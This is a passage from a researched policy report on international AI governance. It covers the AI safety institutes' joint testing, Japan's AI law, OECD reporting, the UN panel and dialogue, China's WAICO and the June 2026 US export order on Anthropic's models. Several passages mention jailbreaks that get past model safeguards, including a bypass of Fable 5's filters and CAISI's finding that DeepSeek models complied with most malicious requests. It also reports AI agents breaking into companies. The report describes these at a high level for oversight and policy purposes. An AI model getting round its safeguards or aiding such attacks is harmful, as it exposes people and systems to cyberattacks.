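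Singapore and South Korea followed this with their own test of how agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no further exercise by the whole network up to late 2026, although the models have changed a great deal since July 2025.

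Adan and colleagues also examined what each member did in the three exercises. The leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and graded the Kiswahili answers, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. There is no record that Canada ran one either, so national wealth can't fully explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether the two countries had chosen their roles. They suggest giving each participant direct access to models and having it lead at least one part of the work. This would do more for a country worried about being left out than a credit in the report, but it would make the exercises slower and harder to compare.

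### The American role since 2025

The United States went from leading the joint tests to shaping their methods. It ran models in the first exercise, helped analyse the second and did not take part in the third, although the hacking strand used a version of Cybench that CAISI, the American institute, had prepared.

The Trump administration gave CAISI its new name and mandate in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. He also asked it to guard against what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NIST, which houses CAISI, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its work in the network should promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter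 authoritarian influence".

CAISI has stayed active on those terms. It hosted the San Diego meeting, where the members began to agree on good practice for automated tests. Their first guidance document, completed in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul, covers how outside testers should define what they want to measure, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records that others can compare. The guidance builds on existing publications, most notably one by NIST, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to address AI agents next.

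The talk of American interests may put an ally off, but the work on a shared testing method is useful. The first exercise showed how easily institutes can get different answers from the same model, and it would be reckless for them to accept each other's results until they can prevent this. A shared method also suits a government that rejects international rules, because it does not oblige anyone to test a particular model or publish the result.

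Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models in August 2026, weeks after agents had broken into companies. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the framework's text, measures or starting date. Some secrecy about hacking tests is sensible, but keeping even the starting date secret makes it hard for an ally to know whether to rely on them.

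CAISI, which the press now calls CAISSI, has been more open about chemistry. In October, Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with it, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other countries' institutes can learn from a published benchmark without an invitation from Washington.

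### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025. The government says it wants to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The law set up a headquarters under the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member, to draw up a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan that December.

Under Japan's AI law, companies must try to cooperate with the government's AI policies. If an AI system violates people's rights, officials can investigate and give the company guidance or advice. The law contains no fines and does not require developers to test frontier models or report incidents. Japan's older laws on crime, copyright and personal data still apply to AI, and they do have penalties.

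Japan's government enforces its AI law mainly through public pressure. In January 2026, when people were using the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, Japanese officials asked X to improve its safeguards and said they would consider further steps if it did not. The EU opened a formal investigation over the same problem. A request is quicker than an investigation and may be enough for a company that cares about its reputation in Japan. For other companies, the government would have to rely on older laws, which contain little about frontier models.

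Japan also set up its own testing institute in February 2024. It is smaller than Britain's and has concentrated on guidance and standards, but it led the second joint exercise with Singapore and Britain and repeated the Japanese tests itself. The Japanese results were among the exercise's more useful because they showed weak safeguards and unreliable automated grading in the language of a rich country with a large AI market, which developers can't dismiss as a problem of obscure languages.

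### The Hiroshima code and the OECD reports

Japan's larger contribution has been diplomatic. As G7 president in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary 11-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks before and after release, watch for misuse, publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, and protect their models against theft. They should also label AI-generated content where they can, support safety research and technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. In 2024 Japan extended the process well beyond the G7 by launching a group of supporters with 49 countries and regions as initial members.

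A code like this is easy to endorse and hard to check. The G7 therefore asked the OECD to create a reporting scheme, which opened in February 2025. A company that takes part fills in a public questionnaire on seven subjects:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
- what it tells the public about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
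- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it supports
- how its work benefits people and the wider world.

The questions are fairly specific, covering, for example, whether outsiders help to test a system and how the company decides that a risk is unacceptable. But companies answer in their own words and can leave out anything they consider confidential, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them.

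Twenty organisations had filed reports when the OECD reviewed the first round in September 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu, and several much smaller organisations. Meta and xAI had not filed. The twenty are a small share of the world's AI developers but account for a large share of frontier development outside China.

The OECD's reviewers found that most of the organisations combined several methods to look for risks, including adversarial testing, and that many used outside experts for some of this work. Large technology companies generally described more advanced methods than smaller ones. Labelling was the least developed area. Only some of the large companies were using or exploring watermarks and similar tools, and many of the others were at an early stage. The review is a useful record of what companies say they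 do, but the reviewers could not check whether a company had described its tests accurately or skipped them before a rushed launch.

The reports still have some value to a foreign government. An official in a country without a testing institute can read how two suppliers claim to handle incidents and ask the vaguer one for details. A company that makes a false statement in a public report might also face legal trouble under ordinary consumer or securities law. But the OECD, unlike the EU's AI Office, can't demand the documents behind a company's answers.

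### How far partners can rely on voluntary arrangements

Suppose AISI discovers that an unreleased American model can help an attacker break into hospital systems. It would tell the developer and, presumably, British ministers. Chile, which is outside the network, would find out only if British or American officials or the company told it. If the developer disagreed with AISI and launched the model anyway, Britain could protest but would have no frontier AI law to stop the launch. Japan would be in the same position.

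The joint exercises do not fill this gap. Most of the models the institutes publicly named were open-weight, so anyone could already download them. The members learned a lot about how to test models, but the exercises gave no other country advance warning about a new frontier model.

Voluntary access has advantages. It began years before a British law could have, and companies may show more to testers they regard as colleagues than to inspectors. A law would also have limits, because Britain has a smaller market than the EU and so less leverage over foreign developers. If a company decided that British rules were too demanding, it could launch in Britain later or not at all, and hospitals and other British users would lose access to the best defensive tools.

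These arrangements should reassure partners that competent people are examining some of the most powerful models, but partners still can't count on an examination every time, on hearing the result, or on a bad result stopping a launch. The committee's proposal to give AISI a legal right of access would help make examinations more consistent. It seems worth the risk of some friction, now that ministers have had to negotiate to keep the access the institute already had.

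Public reporting would be easier to fix. AISI could list every frontier model it has tested, with the dates, how long it had for each test and whether the developer dealt with its main concerns, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has argued for a similar balance, in which testers are open about their aims and methods but can withhold sensitive details such as cyber or biological test questions. The OECD could also ask companies to let an outsider check a few answers in each report. Companies would have little reason to fear either step unless their public accounts were too favourable.

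Better access would not solve the scientific problem that AISI described to the government in November 2026. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Andy Burnham, the prime minister, responded by calling for a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain will hold the group's presidency. Britain and Japan had both signed a new Paris declaration on 9 November. The signatories recognise that the testing network could make results more comparable and accessible to other countries, according to the text reproduced in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Chile would have more reason to welcome that if it also received the results.

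## Developing countries, the UN dialogue and China's proposed AI organization

Most developing countries do not belong to the network of testing institutes, have no frontier developer to regulate, and have markets too small to influence foreign developers. They have more influence at the United Nations, where every country has one vote in the General Assembly. China, which also has a growth-first policy, wants their support. In July 2026 it founded an international AI organisation with 28 other countries, none of them Western.

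### What developing countries ask for

The Group of 77 is the main bloc of developing countries at the UN and usually speaks jointly with China. In a statement that Uruguay read to the General Assembly in February, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for capacity-building (training people and strengthening institutions), affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. It also wanted a full part in shaping international rules, which it said must respect national sovereignty.

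Computing power is probably the hardest of these needs to meet. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's new scientific panel on AI reported that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. Participants at a November 2026 summit in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Sharing makes sense for small countries that could not fully use a large cluster on their own, although most of the chips would presumably still be American.

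Models also perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many of the languages spoken in these countries, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a brief the panel released in November (allAfrica, 2026). The testing institutes had found similar weaknesses in Kiswahili. The panel sees value in countries doing their own testing of models in their languages.

Governments disagree about how much AI to build at home. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Senegal's communications minister said every country, especially developing ones, should build its own capability and adapt AI to its national priorities. El Salvador has relied more on American companies. Its vice president, Félix Ulloa, told the same session that the government had handed out over 1.2 million laptops and tablets, that pupils used Google Classroom every day, and that xAI was providing a free AI tutor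 for each pupil in the state system, according to the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides*, an automatic transcript. He also admitted that some pupils in mountain areas had played solitaire on their new laptops because they couldn't get online. A free tutor can reach children years before a national model could, but xAI may later charge for it or withdraw it.

Barbados asks for protection from AI as well as access to it. At the November summit, an interviewer asked its prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She said yes to both and called the switch "a condition of the sale". The switch would be a useful contract term for a ministry that buys a model over the internet, but it would not stop an agent attacking from a server abroad.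 Barbados is also too small to impose the term alone, although a group of Caribbean governments buying together might be able to.

Rich allies rank their concerns differently from developing countries. When the General Assembly set up the UN's AI bodies in August 2025, the Group of 77 stressed capacity-building and participation, while the EU stressed scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But Mottley's answers suggest that safety matters to poorer countries too. A small state with few banks and one power grid has less to fall back on after an attack.

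### The two UN bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a single resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates.

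The panel mainly summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It publishes an annual report, with shorter briefs in between. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can report that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of agent, but it can't tell governments to ban it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss safety, human rights, open-source models and gaps in capacity. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary.

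Neither body can inspect a model, fine a developer or bind a state, and both must exclude military AI from their work. They also have little money. UN staff support them from existing resources, and the resolution encourages donors to pay travel costs for delegates from developing countries. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies during a review in its session that begins in September 2027.

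### The American objection

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States insisted on a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to a Russian member's links with state institutions.

The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

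America's allies openly disagreed. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and a group of other countries that included Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Britain also supported it, but asked the members to publish how they would use evidence and settle disagreements. This was sensible because a panel that includes experts from rival powers will need a fair way to report disagreement.

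The charge of overreach doesn't fit the panel, which may not even make recommendations, but it fits the dialogue a little better. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the 2027 session are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, and such understandings sometimes become rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, voiced this fear at the Security Council in September 2026, saying that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

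### What the Geneva meeting produced

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. If he was right, the meeting did more than any of the four AI summits to include newcomers.

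The United States attended, but at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The panel presented its preliminary report there, arguing that governments need good evidence to regulate AI but may not get it until it is too late to act. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. On the divide between countries, it concluded that they need the capacity to influence how AI develops as well as access to it. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This probably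 helps the report's standing with governments that agree on little else, but officials in small ministries still have to work out how to respond to it.

The dialogue's own co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found agreement on four points, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
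- Gaps in computing power, connectivity, data and skills still shape which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and children's safety above all, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

Few governments would object to any of this, and the summary doesn't commit any of them to anything. Tanner and colleagues write that more than one of the experts who met at Brookings two weeks later saw the Geneva dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

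One practical result was an improved online hub that lists the UN's AI projects and now has a page for training and fellowships. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another automatic transcript, a UNESCO official who helped present the hub counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, of which only 87 involved more than one body. The portfolio had about 500 AI tools and a similar number of research products, but far less training. The Group of 77 has been asking for training, so the UN could help its members more by shifting the portfolio toward it than by issuing another statement of principles.

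The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea.

### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026, at the end of the Barbados summit, Guterres called on countries to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, and to finish it within a year. He wanted it to include:

- shared safety measures and standards
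- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put the measures into practice.

He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other. The next day he told the Security Council that companies must be accountable too, as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

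Guterres's list covers both cross-border risk and exclusion, which few earlier proposals did. The last item would need funding. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) records that in New Delhi in February he had proposed a global fund of $3 billion for AI capacity. Although this is less than half a percent of what five American companies expected to invest in 2026, the fund was still only a proposal in November.

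A year is very little time. After governments agreed in September 2024 to create the panel and the dialogue, they took eleven months to settle the terms of these two advisory bodies and almost six more to appoint the panel. A framework with independent oversight would be much harder to negotiate. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for one.

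The General Assembly can open talks over American objections, since no country has a veto there. An agreement would be weak without the United States, which has the most frontier developers. But even if the United States didn't sign, countries that buy AI could make an agreed list of tests a condition of purchase. Developers would find that condition harder to ignore if it came from India, Brazil and the EU than if it came only from Barbados, which they might ignore.

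### China's action plan

China is as keen on growth as the United States. Its core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. China has responded to other countries' concerns in warmer language than the United States has, and with much more support for the UN.

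China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan has 13 points, many of which match the Group of 77's requests. It promises to help developing countries build power supplies, networks and data centres, encourages cross-border open-source projects, and calls for cooperation on training. It also backs the UN's panel and dialogue and calls for every country to develop AI in line with its own conditions.

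The plan also addresses safety, calling for timely risk assessments, better testing, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. Any ally of the United States could support these aims, and several are on Guterres's list. But the plan sets no amounts or deadlines and gives foreign testers no right to examine a Chinese model before release, so it offers governments worried about cross-border risk about as much as a summit declaration does.

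The American and Chinese plans differ most in how they approach partners. The United States offers technology to countries that join its alliance and follow its export controls, while the Chinese plan contains no such conditions. Both governments presumably want foreigners to build on their technology, and China may gain as much by pursuing this quietly.

### The new organisation in Shanghai

On the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at an Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' portion. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

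WAICO will be an independent organisation of governments based in Shanghai. Its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. It also describes the organisation as a way to shape global governance outside the UN system, which is somewhat inconsistent with China's support for UN bodies.

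WAICO's functions are still vague. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, and its stated aims cover both development and governance. Xinhua's reports on the signing mention no budget, membership fees or voting rules. These details matter because a body that depends on Chinese money will find it hard to criticise a Chinese company.

China made other offers at the Shanghai conference. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. China's planning agency published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.

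### Inclusion or influence

Supporters see WAICO as a body that finally includes countries left out of other AI forums. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said it could become a leading institution in global AI. Both were guests of the Chinese government, so some politeness is to be expected. The membership is better evidence of the organisation's appeal. Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies with independent foreign policies, seem to have decided that a founding role was worth having. Neither belongs to the G7 or the network of testing institutes.

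Membership could also cost Kazakhstan its place in Pax Silica, if Washington adopts its draft rule against "duplicative initiatives".

Critics doubt that WAICO's members will get much from it. Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that it had few high-level signatories and few African ones, and some described it as more about optics than clear commitments. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), but only 29 countries signed the agreement.

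The pledge of 5,000 training places is also modest, and too small to transform the developing world's workforce. It provides 1,000 places a year, or about 36 for each of the other founders if no other country received any. UNESCO's director-general said in Geneva that his agency had provided training and tools for more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff over the last few years. The Chinese courses may be longer, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

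Another criticism is that a Chinese-led body might make state censorship of AI look normal, since Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect "core socialist values". WAICO's stated aims so far show little evidence of this. But the principle of national sovereignty, which the Group of 77 also wants, leaves each government free to control AI at home as it likes. Citizens may want something else. Before the Geneva meeting, campaigners from the Global South called for an approach to AI grounded in human rights, in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

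In September 2026, China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents with its rival, the United States. The deal is more specific on safety than WAICO, whose members have only general aims so far.

### Chinese open-weight models

The best evidence for the favourable reading comes from Chinese companies. Experts at the Brookings meeting suggested that China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than by making diplomatic commitments. They also noted that several firms were either combining Chinese and American models or turning to Chinese ones where American ones were harder to get or afford.

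Suppose a hospital group in Dakar wants an assistant that understands Wolof. It can download a Chinese open-weight model, train it further on local recordings and notes, and run it on its own servers. It doesn't need permission from the Chinese or US government to keep using the model, and patient data can stay in Senegal. This comes close to what Senegal's minister asked for. No WAICO member has received anything as useful from the organisation.

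The hospital would still need GPUs, reliable electricity and engineers, which the Group of 77 says its members lack. It also may not be able to get the next model. The Brookings participants saw Chinese companies moving under commercial pressure towards a more mixed approach with staged releases. A company that opens its models to win customers can stop when it no longer needs to, and China has not promised other governments that releases will continue.

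Safety is a more immediate concern. In September 2025 the American testing institute, CAISI, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often. CAISI works for a rival government and tested models that are now old, so its figures are weak evidence about the newest Chinese releases. They are still a reason for the hospital to run its own tests in Wolof and French before patients use the system.

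WAICO could help with this by paying for members to test Chinese open-weight models in their own languages and publish the results, including unfavourable ones. That would cost far less than a regional computing centre and would give members some evidence of whether the organisation can act independently of its host.

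## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two American models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The order ended on 30 June. It showed foreign users that they could lose access to closed American models, whereas a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. According to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

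### Eighteen days in June

Shortly before the directive, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system that invited developers to show advanced models to federal officials for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company worked with the American government, Britain's AISI and private testers for thousands of hours in total to try to break Fable's safeguards before launch.

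Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and feared that it could help people carry out cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

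Its older models stayed available, which limited the damage. Few hospitals or ministries could have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days. The order worried other countries mainly because Washington could do the same to a model they had used for years.

On 26 June a second letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the controls on Fable 5. Four days later the Commerce Department ended the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's foreign cybersecurity partners did not automatically regain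 access to Mythos 5, the stronger model, because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government when the controls ended.

### What Anthropic did before the order ended

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The department does not seem to have published any conditions. The best guide to what it wanted is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes a technical fix and several promises.

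Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI, the American testing institute, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to the company.

Anthropic also made four promises:

- to give American officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
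- to tell the government quickly about significant ways around its safeguards, and to share its threat reports before publication
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary testing standard for frontier models.

Anthropic and the government had already been doing some of this together for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the order added. All the specific promises were to the US government. Anthropic hopes the arrangement might become a template for global coordination, but it did not promise to warn any other country about a serious flaw.

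HSF Kramer suggests that cooperating may have worked better for Anthropic than suing would have. It was probably faster. Other developers could draw the same conclusion, and the government was already dealing with OpenAI in a similar way. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners whose identities the government knew. OpenAI called this a short-term step, according to Mayer Brown. No export order was involved, but foreign customers outside the group still had to wait.

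### Is using a model an export?

The order rested on the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the American restrictions on chips. Under its implementing rules, BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, can privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

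The Anthropic letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks that public reports about the models gave the department some factual basis for worrying about those services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners, and it is hard to see how they apply to civilians in allied countries such as Portugal.

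The letter also relied on the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled designs to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, American law treats this as an export to Brazil, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. Under this rule, an export order could apply to people who were already in America, including Anthropic's researchers.

Lawyers disagree about whether someone who merely uses a model receives any controlled technology. When a nurse asks Fable to summarise a patient's notes, her request goes to a server, which sends back an answer. The model's weights stay with Anthropic or its cloud provider. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that such a user never sees the weights, design or source code, and that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing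 it.

BIS's earlier advice also suggests that it lacks power over remote use. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it issued opinions that using software over the internet is not an export if the user gets no underlying technology or source code, and all three are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

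One possible reply from the government is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule exempts that version anyway.

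The other reply is more promising. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some of a model's answers, such as help with software for a cyberattack, might meet that definition, but a summary of a patient's notes would not. To justify blocking both, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

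Under the published rules, the critics have the stronger case about ordinary users. The government has a better case about Anthropic employees who handle the model weights, because copying the weights would clearly transfer the technology. But restricting foreign employees could also remove some of the people needed to repair the safeguards, as Rozenshtein warned three days after the order. The department did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff, even for Mythos 5, until two weeks after the order.

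### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the order. The company builds AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law largely protects from restriction.

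According to TechSpot, Legion said that Fable 5 was integral to its platform and that each day without it eroded the company's ability to survive. That is a strong claim, since Legion could have used the model for only three days, although a small company may well have rebuilt its product around the new release in that time.

The order ended a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on its legality seems to have followed. American courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force. They sometimes make an exception for short-lived orders that the government could repeat, and one would be reasonable here. Without a ruling or a new law, the Commerce Department could send a similar letter and the same arguments would start again.

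Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also made people suspicious of the government's motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but in September a divided appeals court found that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Those rulings concern military purchasing, so they don't establish why the Commerce Department acted in June. But even the possibility that a domestic dispute contributed to the shutdown is unsettling for allies, because they could have done nothing to prevent it.

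### Evian and the allied reaction

The order came just before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Bracy wrote in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the shutdown was "sending ripples across the globe" as they gathered. The other six G7 countries were close American allies whose citizens had just lost access to the models. Their leaders could complain to Trump in person at the summit, but none of them got a quick exemption. The order stayed in full force for more than a week afterwards, and the first exceptions went to American organisations.

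Britain reportedly tried the hardest to get an exemption. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had his government spend the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for British access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. That account comes from The Telegraph, whose anonymous source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Neither government seems to have confirmed this publicly. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, which draws on the same report, says the White House was preparing to refuse, not that it had refused. It adds that American officials expected any relaxation to apply to the whole world.

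Britain therefore probably asked, but it is less certain that it was formally refused. Fable 5 later returned for every country at once, which fits the officials' prediction. The episode still casts doubt on the idea that cooperation earns an ally secure access, because AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the order's wording would have covered AISI's own British testers.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, repeated her statement from the chip dispute that Europe was not a security risk, according to The Star. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney raised concerns about relying on a concentrated AI industry, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, which cites the Associated Press. The website lists Japan as neutral on the order, although Japanese officials had already warned of becoming an "AI colony". France had an interest in the argument for European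 alternatives because it is home to Mistral, the EU's best-known model developer, and President Macron had been courting investors in French AI since the Paris summit.

Critics outside government were blunter. In Britain, Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, asked whether the country was ready to lose access to the latest technology. In the United States, *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, called the order the same compulsory approval system that the president had disclaimed ten days earlier. The libertarian Cato Institute warned that AI companies would now have to worry about "creative" uses of other laws. Neither American group usually wants stricter AI regulation, so their objections are hard to dismiss as European resentment.

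### Announcements and money

The order strengthened the case for domestic AI, but governments already had some of the plans that might be credited to it. On 12 June, the day of the order, Japan adopted an intellectual property programme that addressed dependence on a few AI suppliers, so the programme cannot have been a response. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act already included "sovereignty" levels for cloud services, according to Tech Jack Solutions. These levels might help public bodies choose suppliers that a foreign government can't easily control.

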